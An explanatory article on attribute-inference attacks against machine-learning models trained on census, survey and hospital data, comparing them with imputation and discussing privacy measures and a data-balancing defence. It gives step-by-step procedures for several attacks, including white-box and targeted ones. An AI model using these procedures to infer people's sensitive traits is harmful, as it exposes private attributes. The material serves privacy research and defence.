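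The researchers also used the steak survey to test the attacks on an attribute with four possible values, the respondent's age group. The confidence-score attack was right for 47% of people and the label-only attack for 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. For 75 people, the tree predicted their true steak preference with only one of the four age groups as input, and the label-only attack was right for 96% of them. But the researchers had too few respondents to hold any back from training, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on other people.

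On the GSS and the census data, the researchers did hold back records from training, and the attacks worked equally well on the people held out. This counts against the reasoning behind the confidence-score attack, because if the attack worked by exploiting the model's training on the target's record, it should have done worse on those people. The attacks evidently exploit patterns that hold across the population.

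### Why labels can do almost as well as scores

In the census data, the sensitive attribute and the label have two values each. If changing "single" to "married" moves a model's prediction from low income to high income, only "married" gives the true label for a high earner, and only "single" gives it for a low earner. The attacker therefore records high earners as married and low earners as single, and the attack model trained on these records learns only that rule.

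The results match this explanation. Income accounts for 90.4% of the total input importance in the attack model built against the census tree, and 100% in the one built against the network. The second attack model flagged 7,565 married people and 1,208 single people. Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz report exactly these numbers of married and single people earning more than $50,000 in the dataset in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, so the attack flagged every high earner and nobody else.

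Adding confidence scores leads to nearly the same rule. Against the tree, the attack flagged 8,678 of the 8,773 high earners as married, but only 230 of the 26,449 low earners. Its precision was 86%, close to the share of high earners who are married. It missed more than half of the married people because most of them earn less than $50,000. The attacker already knew everyone's income and learned from the queries only that high earners are more likely to be married.

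Confidence scores help more when the label reveals less about the sensitive attribute. The GSS tree gave the wrong label with both answers for 4,305 people, 23% of whom had watched an X-rated film. For these 4,305 people, the attack had a precision of 33% with scores and 27% with labels alone. When both answers gave the right label, the precision was 22% with scores and 20% with labels alone, and about 20% of the people had watched such a film.

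*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* tests more directly how much the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label matters. It varies that correlation across 19 training sets sampled from census data and 19 from Texas hospital data. Both attacks improved as the absolute correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 on the census data and from 0.3 to 0.9 on the hospital data. The sign of the correlation made no difference, because swapping the names of the two labels reverses it.

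The sensitive attribute's importance in the target model is a poorer guide to how well an attack will work. Mehnaz and colleagues found that marital status accounts for 9.6% of importance in the census tree and the film question for 7.3% in the GSS tree. Although these figures are close, the attacks did far better on the census data. The researchers suggest that that dataset's more even base rates contributed to the difference.

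### When the attacker lacks other attributes

If an attacker does not know the target's occupation or education, the confidence-score attack tries every combination of the unknown values. For each candidate value of the sensitive attribute, it counts how many combinations make the model predict the true label, and it chooses the candidate with the highest count. If the counts are equal, it adds up the confidence scores of the correct predictions for each candidate and chooses the one with the highest total. If no combination gives the true label, it chooses the candidate with the lowest total score.

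This can take millions of queries. The census attack needs 70,444 queries when only marital status is missing, 986,216 when occupation is also missing, and 118,345,920 when capital gains are missing too. On a service that charges per prediction, the last attack would cost 1,680 times as much as the first.

The label-only attack needs no extra queries when a record is missing attributes. Its attack model is a collection of decision trees, and each tree stops at the first split that uses a missing attribute and returns the prediction stored there. When Mehnaz and colleagues removed up to nine attributes from the census records, the attack performed almost as well as before.

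The confidence-score attack also kept nearly all its success when one or two attributes were missing. This is less surprising given that the attacker still knew everyone's income (the true label), which both attacks rely on far more than on anything else. The experiments never hid income, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against someone whose income is unknown.

In a separate test on the steak survey, the attacker knew neither a person's age group nor whether they drank alcohol, and inferred each without using the other. Accuracy on age fell from 47% to 45% with scores and from 40% to 38% with labels alone. For alcohol, the MCC fell from 0.10 to 0.07 with scores and from 0.15 to 0.01 with labels alone.

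### Building the attack model from invented records

Dibbo and colleagues designed an attack that requires even less knowledge. The attacker makes up records to query, and needs only the predicted labels and a list of each attribute's possible values to build the attack model.

1. Choose random values for all the non-sensitive attributes.
2. Complete this invented record with each candidate value of the sensitive attribute, and query the model with each version.
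3. If every version produces a different label, add them all to the attack dataset. Otherwise, reject them all.
4. Change some of the non-sensitive attributes at random and repeat. After two rejections in a row, halve the number of attributes to change, but always change at least one.
5. Train an attack model to predict the sensitive value from the other attributes and the predicted label.

Changing fewer attributes after repeated rejections keeps the search closer to the records it has already tried. The researchers gave the attack the same total number of queries as the earlier attacks and also tested a version with half as many.

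The savings apply to building the attack model. To infer something about a real person, the attacker still has to enter that person's known attributes and label.

Step 3 also limits where the attack works. A model with two labels can't give each of three genotypes a different label, so the attacker would reject every record. The researchers state that the sensitive attribute must have fewer values than the model has labels, but their census test has two of each, so equal numbers are enough. If the sensitive attribute has little effect on the label, the attacker collects few records or none.

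Dibbo and colleagues tested the attack on the census data, the steak survey and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The model for the youth survey predicts how people rate their lives, and the attacker tries to infer their answer about marijuana use, to which 18.9% said "yes". The researchers attacked trees, networks and logistic regressions, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. The table gives the MCC for the two surveys.

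| Sensitive attribute | Attack | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | Labels only, real records | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Marijuana use | Invented records | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Marijuana use | Invented records, half the queries | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Drinks alcohol | Labels only, real records | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Drinks alcohol | Invented records | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
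| Drinks alcohol | Invented records, half the queries | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

The researchers describe their attack as comparable to earlier ones and more stable across models. On the census data, both versions reached an MCC of 0.44 against all three models, but they flagged the same 7,565 married and 1,208 single people every time. Their predictions again followed the income rule, which an attacker can find with very little information about the model.

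The survey results are weak, and several are worse than chance. When the attack with all its queries targeted the steak tree, 77% of the people it flagged drank alcohol, compared with 80% of all respondents. One possible reason is that random combinations of attributes describe people unlike any real respondents, so the model's behaviour on those combinations may be misleading.

### Training on complete records

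The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing the security of machine-learning models, includes a more conventional black-box attack. The attack trains a prediction model, by default a neural network, to infer the sensitive attribute from the other attributes and the target model's prediction. The user can also supply the true labels.

To train this attack model, the attacker needs complete records, including the sensitive value, for a group of people. The attacker queries the target model once per record to get its prediction. The attack model predicts the sensitive value directly, so the attacker doesn't have to try every possible value, and the attack also works on continuous attributes such as income without dividing them into bands.

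The attack model also needs the target model's prediction for the person under attack. The attacker can't get this with an ordinary query, because the query would have to include the unknown sensitive value, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as a lender's decision about a real applicant. If the prediction isn't available, the documentation suggests using the true label instead, in which case the attacker has no output from the target model for that person.

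An attacker could also use the same complete records for imputation, so the toolbox includes two baselines that never query the target model. The first predicts the sensitive attribute from the other attributes alone, and the second also uses the true label. The second is the fairer comparison for an attacker who knows the label, because a label such as income can reveal a great deal about the sensitive attribute by itself.

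## What the model adds to guessing from population statistics

Fredrikson and colleagues report that the warfarin attack predicted VKORC1 genotype up to 22 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common genotype. It was only about 3 points more accurate for patients whose records were used to build the formula than for other patients. Both figures are sound, but the 22-point gain is relevant to whether the formula should be published, while the 3-point difference is relevant to patients deciding whether to contribute their records.

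### Two ways to measure leakage

The gain from a model compares an attacker who has it with one who doesn't:

Gain = Pr[correct guess with the model] − Pr[correct guess without it].

The advantage that Yeom and colleagues use gives the attacker the model in both cases and compares training records with the general population instead.

How much the model adds depends on what the attacker knows without it. The 22-point gain is measured against a guesser who ignores everything about the patient. The attacker in the warfarin study knew at least some basic demographics and might have used them to guess better than that without the formula. An attacker able to train the study's "ideal" model, which predicts the genotype directly, would lose accuracy by switching to the formula.

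Yeom and colleagues also wrote down a version of the gain with the strongest possible opponent. This guesser has no model but knows exactly how attributes and labels combine in the population, and always names the likeliest value:

S(v, y) = the value of t that maximises Pr[t | v, y].

The alternative measure is then

Adv_S = Pr[attack correct | target from the training set] − Pr[S correct | target from the population].

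Even with the model, no attacker can beat this guesser on people outside the training data, because their records had no effect on the model and the guesser already knows the population perfectly. The attack's accuracy on the population is therefore at most the guesser's, so Adv_S cannot exceed the ordinary advantage. On the warfarin data, the gain is seven times the advantage only because the attack is compared with a guesser who knew very little.

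Yeom and colleagues still preferred the ordinary advantage. Adv_S rises when a model is accurate on its training data, whether that accuracy comes from overfitting or from a general trend the model has learned. They attribute the trend to the population rather than to the model, and wanted a measure that excludes it.

They acknowledge that their choice lets an attacker increase the advantage by doing worse on outsiders. The reverse happened in an experiment that Yeom and colleagues reported in 2017. They told the attacker whether each warfarin patient was in the training data, so that the attacker could assume the right size of error for each group. For CYP2C9, the attack became more accurate on outsiders while its accuracy on training patients stayed the same, so the advantage fell.

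### Overfitting and influence

Overfitting is the main source of the advantage. The simplest membership test for a classifier decides that a record was in the training set if the model predicts the record's label correctly. Yeom and colleagues prove that this test's advantage equals the model's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on other data. Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network on Texas hospital records that predicts 61% of procedures correctly on its training records and 46% on others, so the test has an advantage of 0.15. Their network for census data is 88% accurate on its training records and 86% on others, so the advantage is only 0.02.

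Attribute inference also depends on how much the sensitive attribute influences the output. In the earlier regression example, errors are twice as large for outsiders as for training members, and here the attribute has two equally common values. If the attribute has no influence, the attacker can only guess at random for both groups. As its influence grows, the attack starts to work on members first, because their smaller errors obscure less of the attribute's effect. The advantage peaks at 0.16, when changing the attribute moves the output by about 2.7 times the members' typical error. This is exactly half the advantage of 0.32 that membership inference achieves on the same model with the best error threshold.

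Beyond the peak, the attack becomes almost as accurate on people outside the training data as on members, so the advantage shrinks towards zero while the attack's gain over a coin toss approaches 50 percentage points. A model can therefore reveal nearly everyone's sensitive attribute even though the advantage is close to zero. Even with extreme overfitting, where the model's errors are negligible for members and enormous for everyone else, the advantage can't exceed 1/2 for an attribute with two equally common values, or 1 − 1/m for one with m values.

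Yeom and colleagues conclude that attribute inference is at least as hard as membership inference, because any advantage at inferring attributes carries over to detecting training members. But an attack that infers an attribute by picking a value at random and then running a membership test keeps only part of the test's advantage.

That retained advantage may contain no information about the attribute. Suppose a membership test accepts 90% of training records and 60% of other records, regardless of genotype. With three possible genotypes, the attacker returns the right one for 30% of members and 20% of outsiders, an advantage of 0.10. Yet when the attacker gives an answer, it is right one time in three, the same as random guessing, so the advantage comes entirely from detecting membership.

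### Telling a record from a near-copy

An attacker who infers a genotype through a membership test needs a test that accepts the true record and rejects copies with other genotypes. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, found that existing tests can't do this. They tried five published membership attacks, three black-box and two white-box, on neural networks, support vector machines, logistic regressions and random forests, using eight datasets from three public sources. The attacks could tell training records from typical outsiders, but did far worse when the outsider closely resembled a training record. The three attribute inference attacks the researchers then built on membership attacks had a negligible advantage, even against heavily overfitted classifiers.

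The usual membership experiment draws its outsiders from the whole population, so most of them are a long way from any training record. Zhao and colleagues define a harder task, strong membership inference:

1. Pick a record at random from the training set.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, show the attacker that record. On tails, show a plausible record within a distance r of it.
3. Ask the attacker which of the two it is.

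For yes-or-no attributes, the distance is the number of attributes that differ, so a copy with one wrong answer is at distance 1. For continuous attributes, it is the sum of the differences.

Shopping records show why small distances are a problem. Two customers' baskets may differ in dozens of items, and an overfitted model may be much more confident about the customer in its training set. But if the attacker removes one item from that customer's basket, the input barely changes. The model will often be almost as confident as before, so the altered basket will also pass the membership test.

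Zhao and colleagues prove that success at ordinary membership inference doesn't guarantee success at the strong version. They also prove that attribute inference is possible only if strong membership inference is also possible, even if the attack never uses a membership test. Intuitively, anyone who could reliably name the missing value of a training record could also tell that record apart from copies with the wrong value.

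The proofs assume that near-copies are about as plausible as the real record. Otherwise, the attacker could rule out a copy without querying the model, because such people hardly exist. The assumption seems reasonable for shopping data, where removing a few items from a basket rarely makes it odd, but less so when the known attributes almost determine the sensitive one. The negative result therefore concerns what a model reveals about its training records beyond the patterns in the population. It is consistent with the earlier attack on marital status in the census data, which worked equally well on people outside the training set.

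Zhao and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the warfarin experiments, in which the advantage grew with overfitting. But the warfarin models predicted a quantity, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers.

Attackers do better at approximate attribute inference, where a guess counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the truth. A membership test that can't distinguish an income of $52,000 from one of $53,000 may still reject $150,000, because that version of the record is much further from the one in the training set. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks did significantly better at this task, and that the advantage grew as the model overfitted more. The looser standard helps when an attribute is continuous, or when several attributes are missing and the attacker only needs to get most of them right. It doesn't help with a single yes-or-no attribute, because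 a wrong guess can't be close to the right answer.

### Comparing the attacks with imputation

Survey researchers have used imputation to fill in missing answers since the 1970s. The crudest methods insert the average or copy the value from a similar record, as the US census does. Better methods estimate Pr[t | v] for each possible value t and choose the most likely one. Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network to estimate this probability and compared it with the attacks that query a model.

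The researchers thought the datasets in earlier experiments were too small, so they compiled two larger ones from public files. Texas-100X is the hospital dataset with 100 surgical procedures. Census19 holds 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census survey, with 12 attributes such as age, marital status, education, occupation and native country. The target model for Census19 predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 50,000 records. They left race out of the Texas model when ethnicity was the sensitive attribute being inferred, because the two are highly correlated.

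The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for four sensitive attributes. The attacks are those of the previous section.

| Method | Census19: gender | Census19: race | Texas-100X: gender | Texas-100X: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 52 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Imputation | 59 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Membership test | 57 | 65 | 57 | 58 |
| Highest confidence in the true label | 63 | 6 | 62 | 64 |
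| Confidence-score attack | 63 | 6 | 59 | 60 |
| Confidence × population rate | 64 | 83 | 68 | 74 |

Three of the four attacks did worse than imputation on every attribute except gender in the census data. On race and ethnicity, they also did worse than always guessing the most common value. Race has seven possible values, and the two attacks that ignore population rates were right for 6% of people, while picking a race at random would be right for 14%. Presumably the network's confidence was often highest for a rare race, and these attacks don't correct for rarity.

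Only the attack that multiplies the model's confidence by the population rate beat imputation throughout, and that rate is the estimate that imputation uses. Its lead was 1 to 5 points. Even this lead may not come from the model, because every attack in the table uses the label, while imputation as Jayaraman and Evans define it uses only the person's other attributes. The lead was largest for gender in the census data, where the label is whether someone earns over $90,000. If men are more likely than women to earn that much, imputation that also used the label could have reduced the lead.

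### The hundred likeliest records

On ethnicity, imputation was no more accurate than answering "not Hispanic" every time, but it could still have identified some Hispanic people. Jayaraman and Evans therefore drew 10,000 candidates from each model's training set, ranked them by each attacker's score and checked the top 100 for Hispanic patients in the Texas data and Asian people in the census data. Picking at random would give a positive predictive value of about 0.28 in Texas and 0.06 in the census.

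They also designed a white-box attack, for someone who can read the values inside the network:

1. Take the auxiliary records, whose ethnicity the attacker knows, and enter every patient as Hispanic.
2. Note the activation of each neuron, and calculate how strongly it correlates with the patient really being Hispanic.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
4. Enter the target record as Hispanic and average those ten activations, giving more weight to neurons with higher correlations.

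Since the attack enters every patient as Hispanic, the activations can differ only because of the other attributes. It is therefore also a kind of imputation, from the network's activations. The best neuron in the Texas network had a correlation of 0.39.

The next table shows the positive predictive value among the top 100, averaged over five runs, for attackers who hold 5,000, 500 or 50 auxiliary records from the same population as the training data. In the combined attacks, a small decision tree combines the imputer's estimate and the score from the model into one score.

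| Attacker | Texas: 5,000 | Texas: 500 | Texas: 50 | Census: 5,000 | Census: 500 | Census: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Black-box alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Black-box and imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| White-box alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| White-box and imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

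On its own, the black-box attack did no better than chance on either dataset, even though the conditions favoured the attacker. All the candidates were training records, and the Texas network overfits enough for a simple membership test to have an advantage of 0.15. The result fits what Zhao and colleagues found about near-copies.

Combining the black-box score with imputation rarely helped. When the attacker had 5,000 Texas records, the decision tree had access to both sources but used the imputer's estimate almost exclusively. With only 50 records, the combination scored 0.33 and imputation alone scored 0.24, but 0.33 is only slightly better than picking patients at random, and 0.24 is worse.

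The white-box attack, by contrast, does better than imputation when the attacker has few patient records. With 5,000 records, the white-box attacker's 0.64 is within the margin of error of imputation's 0.62. With 50 records, imputation falls to 0.24 while the combined white-box attack still reaches 0.50, meaning that half of the 100 patients it flags are Hispanic. Multiplying the white-box score by the imputer's estimate, instead of using a decision tree, gives 0.62 with 500 records, the same as imputation alone achieves with 5,000.

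### Why the model helps an attacker with little data

Fifty Texas records include about 14 Hispanic patients, too few to show how ethnicity varies with diagnosis, charges, age and other attributes. The target network has already learned such patterns from 50,000 patients. An attacker who can read its neurons only has to find out which ones correlate with ethnicity, which takes far fewer examples than learning the patterns themselves. As the attacker collects more records, those records reveal the same patterns and the network adds less. With unlimited records, the attacker would become the perfect guesser in Yeom and colleagues' alternative measure, who can learn nothing from a model about people outside its training data.

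Having unrepresentative records has a similar effect to having few records. Jayaraman and Evans gave the attacker 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where about a fifth of patients are Hispanic. Imputation dropped from 0.62 to 0.44, while the white-box attack used alone stayed at 0.49. Imputation did as well with records from the seven largest hospitals, where 30% of patients are Hispanic, as with records from the whole state. On the census data, with 500 records from the least populous areas, imputation reached 0.46 and the white-box attack reached 0.85.

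Some of these gaps probably exaggerate what the model contributes. On the census data, the imputer did worse with 500 records (0.25) than with 50 (0.55), which suggests that its training was unreliable on small samples. Native country is one of the known attributes, so an attacker with no auxiliary records could flag people born in Korea or Vietnam and presumably score above 0.25. The imputer in these experiments had only the data, whereas a real attacker would also have general knowledge.

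The network also exposed some patients whom imputation would have missed, even when the attacker had 5,000 Texas records. In each run, about 76 patients scored above 0.90 in the white-box attack although the imputer gave them at most a 0.30 chance of being Hispanic. About 39 of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans consider these 39 the people whom releasing the model harms most, since an attacker without it would have put them in the majority group. But the attacker can't tell them from the other 37, so inferring that a patient in this group is Hispanic would be wrong nearly half the time. In the census data, about 4 people met the equivalent criteria, and 3 of them had the sensitive attribute.

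### Whether a population pattern can breach someone's privacy

Researchers disagree about whether an attack that only exploits population patterns violates anyone's privacy. Frank McSherry, a co-author of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, addressed the question in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* describes as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Jayaraman and Evans cite the post for the view that statistical inference is simply science and no threat to privacy. There is a good case for this view. Medical research aims to discover general facts, such as which genes affect the dose of a drug, and these facts apply to people whether or not they took part. If using a general fact to guess something about a person breached their privacy, publishing almost any medical finding would enable a breach.

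Cormode took the opposing view in 2011, counting any improvement in guesses about a person as a privacy risk. Jayaraman and Evans agree in part. They see no additional risk in releasing a model if the population pattern is already public and the attacker could impute the value anyway. If the pattern isn't public, they consider an attack that beats imputation a legitimate cause for alarm. Their own datasets are public, so releasing these networks would do no harm by this criterion. The experiments matter as a stand-in for cases where hospitals and companies hold private records.

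The positions differ most clearly over someone who was never in the training data. Suppose a woman starts taking warfarin years after the consortium published its formula, and an employer finds out her dose. Based on Lantz's tests on patients outside the data, the employer would be about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to identify her VKORC1 genotype by using the formula than by guessing the most common one.

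In McSherry's view, nothing of hers has leaked, because no one used her record and she could not have changed the formula by refusing to take part. The advantage measure reflects this view. It uses people like her to calculate the figure it subtracts, so their exposure, however great, never adds to the measured leak. In Cormode's view, the employer is now more likely to guess correctly, at her expense, and it makes no difference to her whose records produced the formula.

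Under Jayaraman and Evans's criterion, the answer depends on what the employer could have learned elsewhere. Fredrikson and colleagues counted more than 50 papers on predicting warfarin doses from genes by early 2013, so she probably gains little from one more formula. If the link between gene and dose had been known only from one hospital's private records, publishing the model would have created the risk.

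The Texas experiment directly tested whether removing patients' records from the training data protects them. Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 exposed Hispanic patients and trained a new network without them. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other Hispanic patients had become exposed. It isn't clear that removal protected even the remaining 16, because retraining alone may change which patients fall on which side of the thresholds.

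McSherry's argument is therefore convincing as a defence of research and of the people who collect its data, but it doesn't show that publishing a model is harmless to outsiders. For them, the relevant measure is how much more an attacker with realistic knowledge can infer with the model than without it. The choice of measure also affects the remedy. Someone who is at risk only because a model overfits to their record can withhold that record, but someone exposed by a population pattern has to rely on the model's owner to restrict who can use the model or what it discloses.

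## Why some groups are easier to attack than others

An attack that barely beats chance across a whole dataset can still be reliable against some people in it. Researchers call this disparate vulnerability. In the invented example below, each group has equal numbers of high and low earners, and equal numbers of married and single people. As in the earlier census attacks, the attacker learns from queries to guess "married" for every high earner and "single" for every low earner.

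| Group | People | High earners: married / single | Low earners: married / single | Correct guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 160 | 80% |
| B | 1,000 | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 50% |
| Both | 1,200 | 330 / 270 | 270 / 330 | 660 | 55% |

The 55% figure understates the risk, because an attacker who knows to ignore group B is right for four in five of the remaining people. The groups differ in how closely marital status is tied to income. When both attributes are evenly split within a group, the rule is right for a share (1 + r)/2 of its members, where r is the strength of the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. Here r is 0.6 in group A and 0 in group B. If a model learns this difference, changing the marital status in a query will affect its output more when the query describes someone in group A.

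### Gaps in real data

Mehnaz and colleagues reported the first such gaps in 2022. Their label-only attack on a census network inferred marital status correctly for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. Among racial groups, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2%. In 2023, Dibbo and colleagues found almost the same gap between the sexes with their attack from invented records, and also measured other gaps. They then retrained the networks with mutual information regularisation, which penalises a model when its output depends on a chosen attribute, here the one that defines the groups. The table gives the gaps in attack accuracy, in percentage points.

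| Sensitive attribute | Groups compared | Gap | Gap with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status (census) | Women and men | 23.5 | 37.7 |
| Sex (census) | Married and single people | 11.5 | 34.3 |
| Marijuana use (youth survey) | Black and mixed-race respondents | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Marijuana use (youth survey) | Separated respondents and those coded as skipping the marital question | 3.3 | 21.7 |

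(The 34.3 is doubtful. The accuracies in the paper's text, 53.2% for single people and 46.6% for married people, imply a gap of 6.7.)

Each group needs its own baseline. Mehnaz and colleagues compared the two sexes only with random guessing, which is right about half the time for both. If about 86% of the women in the data are single, answering "single" for every woman would work as well as the attack.

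The cause of the gaps was unclear at first. The network in the 2022 study predicted income better for women (92.4%) than for men (81.4%), but its accuracy didn't correspond to the gaps between racial groups. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, had studied similar gaps in membership inference, where overfitting and group size play a part. Dibbo and colleagues tested those two possible causes and six others, and found that no single one controlled the gaps. The other six describe the labels within a group or the relation between group and label, but none measures how strongly the sensitive attribute correlates with the label inside a group.

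### Finding a vulnerable group with queries alone

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz identify that correlation as a key cause. They created nine scenarios from the 2019 census data, raising the correlation between marital status and income among women while lowering it among men. The attacks worked better on whichever sex had the stronger correlation.

An attacker can't calculate the correlation directly, because that requires knowing who is married. The researchers' substitute is the angular difference, which the attacker can calculate for any group from labels and confidence scores:

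1. Query the model about each person twice, once as married and once as single.
2. Keep the people for whom both queries return the true label.
3. Plot each person as a point, with the confidence for "married" on the horizontal axis and the confidence for "single" on the vertical axis.
4. Fit one straight line through the high earners and another through the low earners, and measure the angle between the lines.

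If marital status makes no difference to the model, each person's two scores are equal, so both lines run at 45° and the angle between them is zero. Suppose instead that the "single" score falls twice as fast as the "married" score among high earners, and that the reverse holds among low earners. The lines then run at about 63° and 27°, an angular difference of about 37°. The researchers compare lines rather than the scores themselves because most scores lie between 0.95 and 1 regardless of the label, which hides the difference.

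To test the method, they divided census records into 51 groups by state and sampled them so that the correlation rose across the states from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. Ranking the states by angle came close to ranking them by actual attack accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the confidence-score attack and 0.91 for the label-only attack, where 1 is a perfect match. A rival attacker with as many complete auxiliary records as the training set contained scored about −0.1. But those records came from the original census, which lacks the correlations the researchers had assigned to the states, so the rival had little chance of finding the right order.

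On ten groups of Texas patients, the rank correlation was about −0.92, meaning the ranking was almost exactly reversed. The researchers count this as a success because a reversed ranking is still informative, but an attacker who followed the published steps would start with the least vulnerable patients. The reversal probably occurs because the correlation between the attribute and the label is negative in the census sample and positive in the Texas one. If so, the attacker also needs to know the sign of this correlation.

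### Two targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker first decides what share of the people in the target dataset to attack. The simpler version uses a single attribute to choose them:

1. Query the model about a random sample of the target dataset.
2. For each known attribute, such as state or occupation, divide the sample by value and calculate every group's angular difference.
3. Choose the attribute whose groups differ most.
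4. Starting with the group at greatest risk, add groups until they make up the chosen share.
5. Run the confidence-score or label-only attack on those people alone.

The nested version combines several attributes. For each one, the attacker finds the highest-risk groups that together contain about half the records, then targets people who are in the riskier half on every attribute. For the last attribute, the attacker adds groups only until they reach the chosen share.

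Both versions need confidence scores to compute the angle, even when step 5 uses only labels, but neither needs auxiliary data. The researchers compared the attacks with two imputation attackers who have auxiliary data and choose targets by testing which groups in it are easiest to infer. One attacker's data match the training data's distribution, and the other's do not. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The sensitive attribute is marital status in the census data and sex in the Texas data.

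| Data and people attacked | Confidence scores | Labels only | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 census: everyone | 62.6 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| 2019 census: 5%, by state | 73.3 | 73.8 | 66.9 | 64.3 |
| Texas: everyone | 61.0 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.6 |
| Texas: 10%, by discharge status | 62.8 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Texas: 1%, by five attributes | 100 | 100 | 78.4 | 43.2 |
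| 1994 census: everyone | 70.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| 1994 census: 10%, by occupation | 81.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| 1994 census: 10%, by four attributes | 86.7 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 68.7 |

Choosing targets by one attribute raised accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points on the census datasets and by 2 to 8 points on the Texas data. The researchers quote gains of up to 20%, but these are relative to the untargeted accuracy. Adding more attributes didn't always help. With 10% of the 2019 census records as targets, the nested attacks were right for about 70% of them, compared with 73% when the attacker used state alone.

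The perfect score in Texas is less impressive than it looks. When the attacker targeted 5% of patients instead of 1%, accuracy was only 66% to 68%. Admitting diagnosis is one of the five attributes, and some diagnoses, such as a complication of pregnancy, reveal a patient's sex without any model. The paper also doesn't give the share of men and women in the subset, so the 100% can't be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common sex.

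The 1994 census data, which Mehnaz and colleagues also used, provide the only test in which the researchers did not set the correlations themselves. Women make up a third of those records, and the untargeted attack of 2022 was right for 85.9% of them. Targeting women would therefore have worked about as well as the four-attribute attack and covered three times as many people. The angle is designed to track correlation, but a lopsided base rate also makes a group easy to infer. In the other two datasets, the researchers had sampled every group to have even base rates.

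### Comparing targeted attacks with imputation

The table can't show how well imputation would do on the people the targeted attacks selected, because each imputation attacker chose different targets. The only comparison on the same people covers five occupations with above-average correlations in the 1994 census. The untargeted attacks beat imputation from mismatched data in three of them (clerical staff, professionals and technical support). Imputation from matching data did about as well as the attacks in two of those three.

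The attacks' advantage over imputation from mismatched data also depends on the size of the mismatch. In another test, the attacks always outperformed imputation when people with one marital status made up only 10% or 20% of the auxiliary records, compared with 52% of the training records. An attacker could use published marriage rates to correct an error that large.

On the 2019 census, the income rule alone should be about as accurate as the attacks. The average correlation across the 51 states is 0.25, so the rule should be right for about 62.5% of people; the attacks scored 61% to 63%. In the two or three states with the strongest correlations, the rule should be right for about 74.5%, and the attacks scored 73% to 74%. The attacks used the model to identify those states, but anyone who already knew them could have done as well with the rule, without querying the model about any individual.

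The claim that black-box attacks add little still holds for an attacker with good population data. On the 1994 census, imputation from matching data beat the single-attribute attacks when the attacks targeted at least a quarter of the records, and tied with them at 10%. But an attacker without such data can use a model to find where a population pattern is strongest. The evidence for this comes mostly from datasets in which the researchers created the differences between groups.

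### From groups to individuals

Kabir, Sultana and colleagues applied the idea to single records in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026). They found that a person's sensitive value is easy to infer when most similar people with the same label share it. Their test marks someone as vulnerable if the proportion of these people who share the value exceeds the base rate. Across three datasets, it correctly predicted whether an attack would succeed for 88% to 99% of records. Only someone who knows the sensitive values, such as the data's owner, can run the test.

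To test whether similar records cause the vulnerability, the researchers took 100 people from the 2019 census and altered the records similar to each person's until half were married. They then trained a new model for each person. One attack inferred marital status correctly for 51 of the 100 people and the other for 49, no better than random guessing. The attacks therefore succeed on people who are typical of those with similar records, and imputation should also get these people right.

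An attacker doesn't know the neighbours' sensitive values, so the researchers also designed a version that generates 2,000 artificial neighbours for each target and calculates the angular difference from them. For an attribute with two values, this takes about 4,000 queries per person instead of two. On the 1994 census, the attacks were about 84% accurate for the quarter of people with the largest angular differences, compared with 70% overall. On the 2019 census, accuracy for that quarter was only about 4 percentage points higher than overall.

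### Balancing the training data

The defence in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* removes the differences in correlation before training:

1. Choose an attribute that defines the groups, and calculate the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label in each group.
2. Find the group with the weakest correlation.
3. Remove records from every other group until its correlation is equally weak.
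4. Train the model on the remaining records.

In the invented example, the correlation in group B is zero. To match it in group A, the owner would have to remove 60 of the 80 married high earners and 60 of the 80 single low earners, leaving 20 people in each of the four categories. Group A would lose 120 of its 200 records.

The next table shows the gap in attack accuracy between the easiest and hardest groups, in percentage points, before and after the defence.

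| Groups | Gap, confidence scores | Gap, labels only | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 census, by sex | 12.5 → 2.1 | 15.0 → 3.6 | Men 73.2 → 73.9; women 78.2 → 77.9 |
| 2019 census, by state | 22.9 → 10.9 | 26.8 → 7.6 | 73.2 → 74.0 |
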